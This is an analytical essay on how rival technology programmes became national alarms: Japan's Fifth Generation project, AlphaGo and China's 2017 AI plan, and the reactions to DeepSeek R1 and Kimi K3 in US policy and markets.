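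The Fifth Generation project's planners aimed for a computer that could perform between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when existing machines performed perhaps tens of thousands. They hoped it could translate between languages, understand speech and give expert advice. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry and the country's electronics companies set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

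### How the plan became an alarm

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, so the country with the best machines for reasoning about knowledge would come to dominate other industries too. They thought Japan had understood this first, and they wanted the United States to set up a national centre for the technology. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a problem, and had co-founded companies that sold them.

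Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, attacked the book's predictions in the *New York Review of Books*. But the fear was plausible, because by the end of 1981 Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for the newest memory chips. Americans had already seen Japanese companies win market share in televisions and cars, so they had some reason to think computers would be next.

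The weak point was that the new computer, unlike Sputnik, did not exist. In 1983 ICOT had little to show except its plan. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a friendly assessment by Philip Treleaven, calls the making of the plan the most valuable part of the project. The organisers gathered Japan's leading experts, collected information from the best people abroad, built a consensus and distributed the result to Japanese industry. This probably helped the companies, but it also produced an impressive document that worried foreigners.

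### The American and European responses

Within three years of the Tokyo conference, the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes.

| Programme | Start | Money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the Pentagon's DARPA | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Parallel computers and AI for a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval battle management |
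| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies | 1983 | Roughly $50 million to $75 million a year, from members | Shared research on chips, software and AI |
| Alvey programme, Britain | 1983 | About £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government | Chips, software engineering, expert systems and user interfaces |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over five years, half from industry | Joint research by companies and universities in different countries |

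DARPA alone therefore spent more than twice what the Japanese project cost.

Britain's programme was the most direct response. After a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference, the government appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The committee recommended a national programme in 1982. Britain had cut its AI research after a hostile official report in 1973, so British AI researchers could also use the scare to regain funding.

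The other programmes had older roots. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman trace DARPA's programme largely to Robert Kahn, the head of its computing office, who already wanted more money for the field. The Japanese project helped the agency sell the programme to Congress. ESPRIT grew out of talks between the European Commission and twelve large companies, which worried about IBM as well as Japan. As with the American education act after Sputnik, people who already had proposals used the shock to get them adopted.

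The scare also led Congress to pass the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. American companies had feared that joint research would break antitrust rules, and the Act reduced that risk. Americans thought Japan was good at getting competitors to do research together, and MCC was partly an attempt to copy that.

### How the Fifth Generation ended

According to the Information Processing Society of Japan's online Computer Museum, ICOT built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The project reached the lower end of its speed target, and its engineers did much of what they had promised, but hardly anybody wanted the result. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls it a disastrous failure and says the software met a cold response even though MITI gave it away free. ICOT's main programme ended in 1992, and two of the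 machines went to a museum in Tokyo.

One reason was that ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that specialised hardware lost its advantage. Logic programming also turned out to be poorly suited to speech and translation, which depend on a great deal of knowledge that nobody knows how to write down as rules. American companies that had bet on specialised AI computers ran into the same trouble in the late 1980s, so many experts shared the Japanese mistake.

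The responses succeeded more as research than as attempts to win a race. DARPA's money supported early work on driverless vehicles and parallel computing, but did not produce the general machine intelligence the agency had hoped for, and DARPA cut back its AI funding in the late 1980s. MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter rules by hand, and is still better known for its ambition than for its uses. The official evaluation of Alvey found that it had brought companies and universities together but had not made the British industry more competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind ICOT, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

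American companies led the computer industry in the 1990s mostly because of microprocessors, personal computers and software, which owed little to these programmes. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that Japan was a formidable competitor, but they misjudged where it was strong. Japanese companies overtook American ones in world semiconductor sales in the mid-1980s, largely by making ordinary memory chips cheaply and reliably.

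### AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment"

AlphaGo was a program that played Go, an ancient Chinese board game with too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, trained it on records of human games and then improved it by having it play against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. In May 2017, it beat China's Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. The Chinese authorities blocked live video of the Wuzhen match at the last minute.

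Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, wrote for the Asia Society that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik Moment" for AI. He was describing the mood in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where he ran a venture capital fund, and he stood to gain from a boom. Others have since used the phrase to explain government policy, but they differ on which match they mean. The South China Morning Post's *China has a competitive AI game plan but success will need cooperation* credits Ke Jie's defeat with spurring a state-directed effort to catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat* credits the match against Lee Sedol.

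Two days after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the South Korean government announced about one trillion won (some $860 million) in AI funding over five years, and President Park Geun-hye openly gave thanks for the "AlphaGo shock". The link between the match and AI policy is harder to establish in China.

China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. In the plan, the State Council also admitted serious weaknesses in basic theory, high-end chips and skilled people, and called for safety assessment,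 laws and ethical norms.

### Whether AlphaGo caused the Chinese plan

Chinese officials and companies had started working on AI before AlphaGo became famous. The head of the search company Baidu proposed a national "China Brain" project in March 2015. That July the State Council included AI in its "Internet Plus" programme for spreading digital technology through the economy. In May 2016 four government agencies issued a three-year AI plan, as China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) reported. CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, opens by stating that the plan is meant to carry out the 2015 programme.

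The best evidence on the 2017 plan itself is a briefing that the State Council Information Office (2017) held the day after the plan's release. Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, said that in July 2016 a group of academicians, including former Chinese Academy of Engineering president Xu Kuangdi, had proposed a major national AI programme. The leadership quickly accepted the idea and ordered a plan, which several hundred experts helped research and draft. The leaders also made AI the sixteenth national science megaproject.

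Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo in Wuzhen could not have caused China's 2017 AI plan, because it happened ten months after the plan was proposed. The drafters were nearly done by then and completed the text six weeks later. At most, the match helped publicize the plan.

The Seoul match is a better candidate, since the academicians made their proposal four months after it. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* carries the passage. Both professors were anonymous, and as AI specialists they stood to gain from the new money. Li Meng did not mention AlphaGo at the briefing, but a Chinese official might not want to credit an American company with inspiring national policy.

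Chinese experts did use the match to argue for a plan. Within weeks, in *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (Deng, 2016), a set of proposals for developing Chinese AI, the Tsinghua University professor Deng Zhidong called for a single national design, a Chinese DARPA and an AI laboratory modelled on Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb. He wrote that China's best research groups were not a generation behind foreign ones and that the country had a short window in which to overtake. He also noted that the heads of Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek were already asking for a national strategy.

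Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), describing a paper by several of the plan's participants, gives the plan the label "2015–2030". The dates may mean that the plan started even earlier, or they may only describe a planning period. AlphaGo probably made leaders readier to accept a proposal that companies and scientists had been working towards for at least a year. It is hard to say more without records of what the leaders discussed.

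The United States may also have been a model for China's AI plan. On 12 October 2016 President Obama's White House published two reports on AI, and a third followed in December. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016), in *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, thought the presidential election drew attention away from the October reports. Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) found the Chinese plan strikingly similar to them, down to many specific recommendations. Both governments' documents favoured long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, training more specialists and preparing for social disruption.

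Elsa Kania, an analyst who helped translate the Chinese plan, went further. She told Metz (2018), in *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, that the American plans and policies of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy. This is unlikely to explain the original decision, which came in July 2016, three months before the first American reports. The academicians could have known that the reports were coming, because the White House had announced its AI review that May, but they could not have read them. Her claim is much more plausible for the strategy's contents. Li Meng said that the drafters had studied foreign plans, and the Chinese text gives other countries' AI strategies as a reason for having one. Some of the resemblance may also reflect how similar most research strategies are.

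### How the Chinese plan alarmed Washington

Some Americans were worried before the plan appeared. *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* (Mozur and Markoff, 2017), published on 27 May 2017, the day Ke Jie lost his last game, reported that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States. The plan then gave worried Americans a date and an official document to point to. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) described the plan in terms of war, although the plan itself referred to international competition and Li Meng had told reporters that it was not meant to challenge any country.

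People who read the whole document were more measured. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus and wrote that it was "not a moonshot", because it had dozens of aims and little explanation of how to reach them. He warned against reading it as a ploy for world domination, because much of it concerned domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population. His co-authors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. Kania, in the same collection, took the ambition more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States.

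The moonshot comparison survived anyway. By February 2018 Metz was reporting that American technologists saw the plan as a direct challenge, and compared it to Apollo. In the preface to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on Chinese military AI, her colleague Paul Scharre presented the Obama reports, the Chinese plan and Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world as successive signs of strategic competition. The Obama reports had helped shape the Chinese plan, which Americans now cited as a reason to do more.

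In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington audience that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. His forecast roughly repeated the targets in China's national AI plan. In August 2018, Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment and created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt went on to chair. The plan was not the only cause, since Congress was already debating Chinese investment in Silicon Valley before its release. But when the commission reported in 2021, it warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.

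Chinese interest in limiting AI's dangers received less attention. A Washington think tank's report on Chinese strategy (CNAS, 2019) describes officials who wanted China to help create norms against the risks of military AI. A senior scholar at a Chinese military think tank privately supported something similar to arms control, though he doubted that anyone could monitor it. The plan's 2030 target was easier to put in a headline than its passages on safety, which an American official could have read as an opening for talks.

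### What came of the plan

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, when the American share was 38 per cent. The Chinese government's AI plan came out more than halfway through 2017, so it can explain only part of that rise. According to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), China's technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets. Singer and Sheehan think the plan's main financial effect was to direct existing state venture funds towards AI, including in inland regions where private investors rarely went.

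By the early 2020s Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed that the country had largely caught up. According to Singer and Sheehan, the leadership discovered after ChatGPT's release that China had fallen behind in a kind of AI its planners had not foreseen. Schmidt's timetable then looked too fast. Although the plan had indicated fairly well where Chinese money would go, it was a poor guide to who would be ahead five years later.

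### Plans and results, allies and rivals

AlphaGo was a demonstrated result, and people drew the right lesson from it about technology, since machines that learn from data did become far more capable. But a Go match could not show whether China was losing, and Deng, who knew the field, thought the gap was small. The Fifth Generation project and the Chinese plan, by contrast, were statements of intent, and foreign audiences heard about each without the doubts. A government that wants money and enthusiasm from its own companies will write an ambitious plan, and a foreign expert who wants money from his own government has no reason to tone it down.

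Waiting would have helped with the Fifth Generation, since it was clear within a few years that the machines had few uses. But ignoring a rival's plans is risky, because a government that responds only to finished products may need ten years to train the people it lacks. Governments can instead fund research that would be worthwhile whatever the rival does, as the better parts of Alvey and DARPA's programme roughly did.

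Because Japan was an ally, the United States had less to fear from losing the race. If the Fifth Generation had worked, Americans would have bought Japanese computers, which would have hurt IBM more than the Pentagon. The two governments fought over trade, and in 1987 opposition in Washington led Fujitsu to drop its planned purchase of Fairchild, an American chipmaker with military customers. But ICOT published its research and received foreign visitors, so outsiders could see its progress. The alarm faded as the project disappointed and Japan's economy slowed.

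With China, American officials had to consider what its army would do with the technology, and a missed target in facial recognition or basic theory was no reason to relax. They could also try to stop China's progress by cutting off its supply of chips, which would have made little sense against Japan.

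## How the release of DeepSeek R1 became a national shock

American officials expected export controls on chips to keep Chinese companies well behind the frontier in AI. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model about as good at mathematics and science as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had trained R1 on American chips and let anyone download it for free. A week later Nvidia, which designed the chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, more than any company had lost before. By then politicians and journalists were comparing R1 to Sputnik.

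### The model and its price

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released on 26 December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek relied mostly on reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The engineers gave the model problems with answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming exercises, and strengthened whatever led to a correct answer. Over many rounds, the model learned to write out its working at length before answering, and to go back when a step looked wrong. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only four months before R1. DeepSeek let users read R1's working, while OpenAI hid most of o1's.

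Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on the test scores available at its release. R1's price was more unusual, at $0.55 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware could also run R1 without paying DeepSeek.

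### What the $5.6 million covered

The most widely repeated number was the training cost, usually given as $5.6 million or "about $6 million". In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The company said this left out earlier research and test runs. It also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

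The figure was therefore for V3's final training run, but in January 2025 people applied it to R1. The extra cost of R1 wasn't public until September, when a peer-reviewed account put the reinforcement learning at about $294,000.

V3 was still cheap to train. Taboga compares its cost with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of about $79 million in computing for GPT-4 and about $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Those figures also cover only computing, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although DeepSeek reported its own cost and outsiders had to estimate the others. The day after R1's release, President Trump had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. Comparing V3's cost with that figure was much less fair, because it set one training run against years of construction. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated at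 the end of January that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

DeepSeek's account of its chips was also in dispute. It said it used H800s, which Nvidia designed for China after the first American export controls in October 2022. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100, which Nvidia sold elsewhere. This can slow training, which spreads the work over many chips that constantly pass results to each other. In *DeepSeek*, a collection of comments from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, Froman (2025) quotes the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum on how DeepSeek's engineers got around this limit by programming the hardware at a low level. Washington extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023, but DeepSeek already had its chips by then, according to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*.

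Alexandr Wang, the head of the American data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't admit it because of export controls. Mercer, Spillard and Martin's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites a post that spread the claim. Wang had an interest in the argument. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

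Rush Doshi, another fellow in Froman's collection, divided the commentators into "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips and that the export controls still worked. The hypers thought DeepSeek's engineers had shown they could manage with scarce computing power, and that the controls were a mistake. Doshi suspected that DeepSeek had benefited from loopholes the government could close, and he thought it was too early to weaken the controls.

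### Why the alarm came a week late

DeepSeek published R1's weights, prices and test scores on 20 January, and the $5.6 million training cost figure had been public since December. The model did not change over the following week, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after the first adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated, as Taboga notes.

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. R1 came out on the day of the inauguration, a public holiday when American markets were closed. Few investors can judge a reasoning model from test scores, so they had to wait for people they trusted to try it. The free DeepSeek app then let anyone with a phone try a Chinese model and watch it work through a problem. By 27 January, the app was first on the App Store chart (Fortune, 2025).

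When investors did react, they mostly sold shares in companies that supply computing power. The table shows Taboga's figures for R1 and for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose release coincided with another fall in share prices in July 2026.

| Share price or index | After R1, 24–27 January 2025 | After Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
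| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Nvidia's share price depended on investors expecting AI companies to keep buying enormous numbers of chips. If a leading model cost only a few million dollars to train, those companies might need far fewer chips. Shares in Meta, which buys chips and builds models, rose. These price changes look much more like a bet on cheaper AI than a judgement that the United States was losing to China. But companies were also reporting results in those days, and Taboga warns against attributing the price changes to the model alone.

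The fall in Nvidia's shares became the main evidence that R1 was a national shock. On 27 January, the day the shares fell, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, spoke of "today's announcement from China", although R1 had been released a week earlier. He apparently dated the event by the market's reaction.

### Who called it a Sputnik moment

The comparison with Sputnik predated R1. Albergotti (2025), in *The real DeepSeek revelation*, recalls that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, made it to him more than two weeks before the market fell. R1's release was still at least a week away, so Lehane must have meant DeepSeek's earlier work, presumably V3. Specialists had been watching the company with admiration for most of a year.

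In *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*, written after the fall, Lehane called for faster construction of AI infrastructure. He compared Stargate, which was to build data centres for his own company, to the American arms industry of the Second World War. Without an acceleration, he wrote, "we're effectively handing the future to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI and an ally of Trump, did the most to spread the phrase "AI's Sputnik moment". He used it to describe R1 in a post on Sunday 26 January, but did not call for any action. Two days earlier he had called R1 "a profound gift to the world", which is nearly the opposite reading. On 6 February two of his colleagues, Sinofsky and Casado, took up the label in *DeepSeek* (2025) and asked how founders, researchers and policymakers should act on it. According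 to NYU Stern's *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025), Lina Khan, who had just stepped down as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was sceptical of calls from people like Andreessen for the government to support American AI companies and weaken regulation.

In his Senate speech of 27 January, *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) said only that the news "has been called" a Sputnik moment. He used it to ask for more of the bipartisan work on AI that he had led in the previous Congress. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, apparently from the next day, he made the comparison himself and reminded senators that America had won the space race.

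Trump preferred to call DeepSeek a "wakeup call". Steidler, in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, quotes him as calling its achievement a positive and telling American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He was more careful than many commentators about DeepSeek's reported cost, saying that nobody really knew whether the figure was true, but that if it was, American companies could get the same result and spend less. NTD's *Trump Says China's DeepSeek a 'Wake-Up Call' for US Tech Companies* reports that he also promised to "unleash" American companies. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported that his AI adviser, David Sacks, thought DeepSeek strengthened the case for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January, so the alarm over DeepSeek can't have been the reason.

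Senator Mike Rounds thought the country was "on the right track" and wanted incentives to keep building in the US, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Senator Josh Hawley went much further with a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, according to Han's *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts*.

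Journalists mostly used the phrase "Sputnik moment" to describe a loss of status. The Diplomat used it in the title of *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025). In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria thought DeepSeek's release was in some ways more significant than Sputnik, because few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company.

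The speakers agreed that DeepSeek was a warning, but they wanted very different responses. Lehane wanted data centres, Sacks wanted fewer rules, Schumer wanted legislation and Hawley wanted separation from China. Lehane and Schumer had each made their request before R1 existed, and Schumer said so. Kingdon described how people with a proposal wait for a problem to attach it to, and the arrival of a cheap Chinese model was a problem that suited many proposals.

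### Analysts who rejected the parallel

Several analysts rejected the Sputnik parallel soon after the market fell. Yasir Atalan of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave two reasons in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. DeepSeek depended on American hardware and drew on American research, while the Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American help. AI also improves in steps that competitors can copy, so no single release settles the contest the way a first satellite does.

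Atalan also expected cheaper models to increase demand for chips. He cited Jevons' paradox, the observation that when people learn to use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it in total. He seems to have been right that demand would grow. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. It's unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from lower prices, because developers were also switching to models that use more tokens for each task.

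Atalan wrote that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet", but that the next Chinese breakthrough might be one unless Washington doubled down on AI infrastructure, encouraged open-source development and overhauled its export controls. His piece therefore keeps most of the urgency of the comparison it rejects. He also wrote that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated R1's release together with releases by three other laboratories, but gave no evidence beyond the timing.

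Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, a London defence think tank, was even less impressed. He pointed out that the training cost excluded hardware, labour and experiments, that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques, and that they could now build on the rest with more computing power. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the controls covered them, so its success was little evidence of whether the controls would work later. DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge. Roberts concluded that China was unlikely to overtake the United States in advanced AI in the medium term, provided that making models larger continued to improve them.

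Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model performance, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic released a stronger model within days. Roberts was right about who would be ahead, but the lead was small. A Mozilla report cited in Mint's *America versus China* put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, 4.4 months behind the top American closed models in September 2026.

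Roberts also described two forms a real Sputnik moment might take. One was a Chinese breakthrough in an entirely different kind of AI, and the other was Chinese companies slowly building cheap models into ordinary business until American policymakers realised they had concentrated on the wrong thing. There is some sign of the slower process. On OpenRouter, the four leading American laboratories' closed models fell from 64 per cent of traffic in January 2025 to 23 per cent in July 2026, although their own traffic grew nearly forty times. The shift in the whole market is probably smaller, because OpenRouter's customers can easily change models and large companies often buy directly from a laboratory.

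Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought the Sputnik analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. A year after the release, Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called the episode "more of a hiccup" because the predicted collapse of the AI boom had not happened.

The comparison with Sputnik describes Washington's reaction better than these critics allowed. In both cases a rival showed the public something that specialists already knew it could do, and politicians responded with proposals they had prepared earlier. The critics were right that R1 did not show China to be ahead, but Sputnik didn't show that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology generally, either. The US Army could probably have launched a satellite in 1956, and the Soviets had announced their missile test in August 1957.

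### What made R1 a shock

R1 contradicted some comfortable beliefs. The Diplomat cites the common saying that Americans are good at inventing things and the Chinese at applying them. Fortune describes the belief that only a handful of companies had the money to build leading models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* cites a prediction by Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT.

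R1 also came from a foreign company and with a single number that anyone could repeat. Its release was followed by a huge stock market loss, and people described it with an analogy that most Americans already knew. Other Chinese releases had some of these features, so comparing them with R1 gives a rough idea of which ones mattered.

V3, DeepSeek's earlier model, is the most useful comparison with R1. It was associated with the same $5.6 million cost figure and could have embarrassed people who believed in a large American lead just as much. V3 impressed specialists, and Lehane already had the analogy ready, but it caused no national alarm. It came out during the Christmas holidays and competed with ordinary chatbots, while R1 matched a kind of model that OpenAI had only just introduced. By late January DeepSeek also had a popular app, and Nvidia's shares had collapsed. The collapse doesn't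 fully explain the different reactions, since R1 was also the better model, but a cheap foreign model was clearly not enough by itself to cause national alarm.

DeepSeek was already famous when it released V4 in April 2026, and the new model was strikingly cheap. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), a column hostile to Chinese models, puts V4 Pro at four cents per task on certain benchmarks, more than 20 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By that summer, V4 was one of the four strongest open-weight models, all of them Chinese. Yet it never gained R1's reputation as a national turning point, perhaps because people now expected cheap and capable models from DeepSeek, though this is partly a guess.

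Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, surprised people. A writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk said in *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in the American AI community was now "a little bit afraid", because they had thought the United States was pulling further ahead. Investors reacted at once, and the main American indices fell about as much as they had after R1. A wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran make it hard to know how much of the drop the model caused.

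Moonshot had no figure comparable to DeepSeek's $5.6 million. It charged about half as much for K3 as OpenAI charged for its best model, but K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29 per cent less. Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese companies that sold similar models and had few other businesses, suffered the heaviest losses. Within days Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers, which lends some support to what Atalan and Roberts had written about chips.

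The American discussion of K3 also combined rivalry with safety concerns, whereas the argument in January 2025 had mostly been about who was ahead. ChinaTalk's writers wondered whether Beijing had any way to catch a dangerous model before a company published its weights. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reported both safety worries and American threats of sanctions.

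Because all four models were Chinese, comparing these releases can't show how much DeepSeek's nationality affected the reaction. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a partial answer that January when he argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling costs, and that the novelty was a Chinese company getting there first. Amodei was defending export controls and competed with DeepSeek, but if he was right about the trend, an American laboratory could have published the same result without drawing comparisons to Sputnik.

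### Four readings of one chip

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release, using texts from the US government, Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), the American discussion site Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They examined the political story each group attached to physical things. Chips were linked to sovereignty, data centres to scale, and files of model weights to openness.

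The four groups of sources discussed chips in quite different ways. American government texts treated them as a point of control with gaps. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to skirt the export controls, and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. On Xinhuanet, chips represented a failed blockade, and one article said R1 had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu celebrated R1, but noted that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mostly connected chips with Nvidia's share price.

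Liu and Widder conclude that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race is not simply a fact. The American evidence for this seems thin, since someone who worries about his Nvidia shares may fully believe in the race. The contrast between officials and everyone else is more convincing, because both governments treated the chip as a test of national strength while the engineers on Zhihu were thinking about software.

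Their more ambitious claim is that talk of a race produces its own evidence, a cycle they call "discursive-material articulation". Officials and executives declare a race and use it to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race, and ask for more. The export controls are their best example. Nvidia made the H800 because of the controls, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials took DeepSeek's success as a reason for further controls. Something similar happened with data centres. R1 might have weakened the belief that better AI needs ever more computing power, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made building data centres more urgent.

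The texts can show how officials justified these policies, but not that governments and companies would have spent less without talk of a race. Trump had announced Stargate before the alarm over R1 began. More worryingly, the cycle could make claims of a race accurate. If each side buys chips and restricts the other because it believes in a race, there probably is one after a few years.

### The Chinese version

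The Sputnik label is awkward for Beijing because it casts China as the Soviet Union, a military rival that eventually lost, and encourages Americans to respond with more money and tighter controls. Chinese officials speaking to foreigners usually reject the idea of a contest. Li Meng said in 2017 that the national AI plan was not meant to challenge any country. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping advocated open-source AI and solidarity between cultures, which ChinaTalk's writers took as an appeal to poorer countries. When Trump declared that September that "whoever wins AI wins", Beijing answered that "confrontation and vicious competition" would make AI hard to govern, according to Mint.

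This position has practical uses. If DeepSeek is a contribution to shared technology, other governments can adopt Chinese models without feeling they have taken a side. If it is proof that a blockade failed, as Xinhuanet wrote, the American controls are pointless and Washington might as well lift them. The story also encourages Chinese companies to do without American suppliers.

Chinese state media claimed much more openly that China was winning when they wrote for domestic readers. Liu and Widder report that in February 2025 Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead, with the United States following. ThePrint quotes a Chinese fund manager who thought DeepSeek's rise made the country a global leader in AI. These statements also frame AI as a race, with China ahead. But Adam Segal, who follows Chinese technology policy for the Council on Foreign Relations,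 noted in Froman's collection that nobody in China was claiming the competition was over, and that people there still worried about getting enough chips.

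## Who promotes the AI race framing, and whether the public shares it

Some of the people who presented DeepSeek R1 as proof of a race with China had been making the same case for years. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts.

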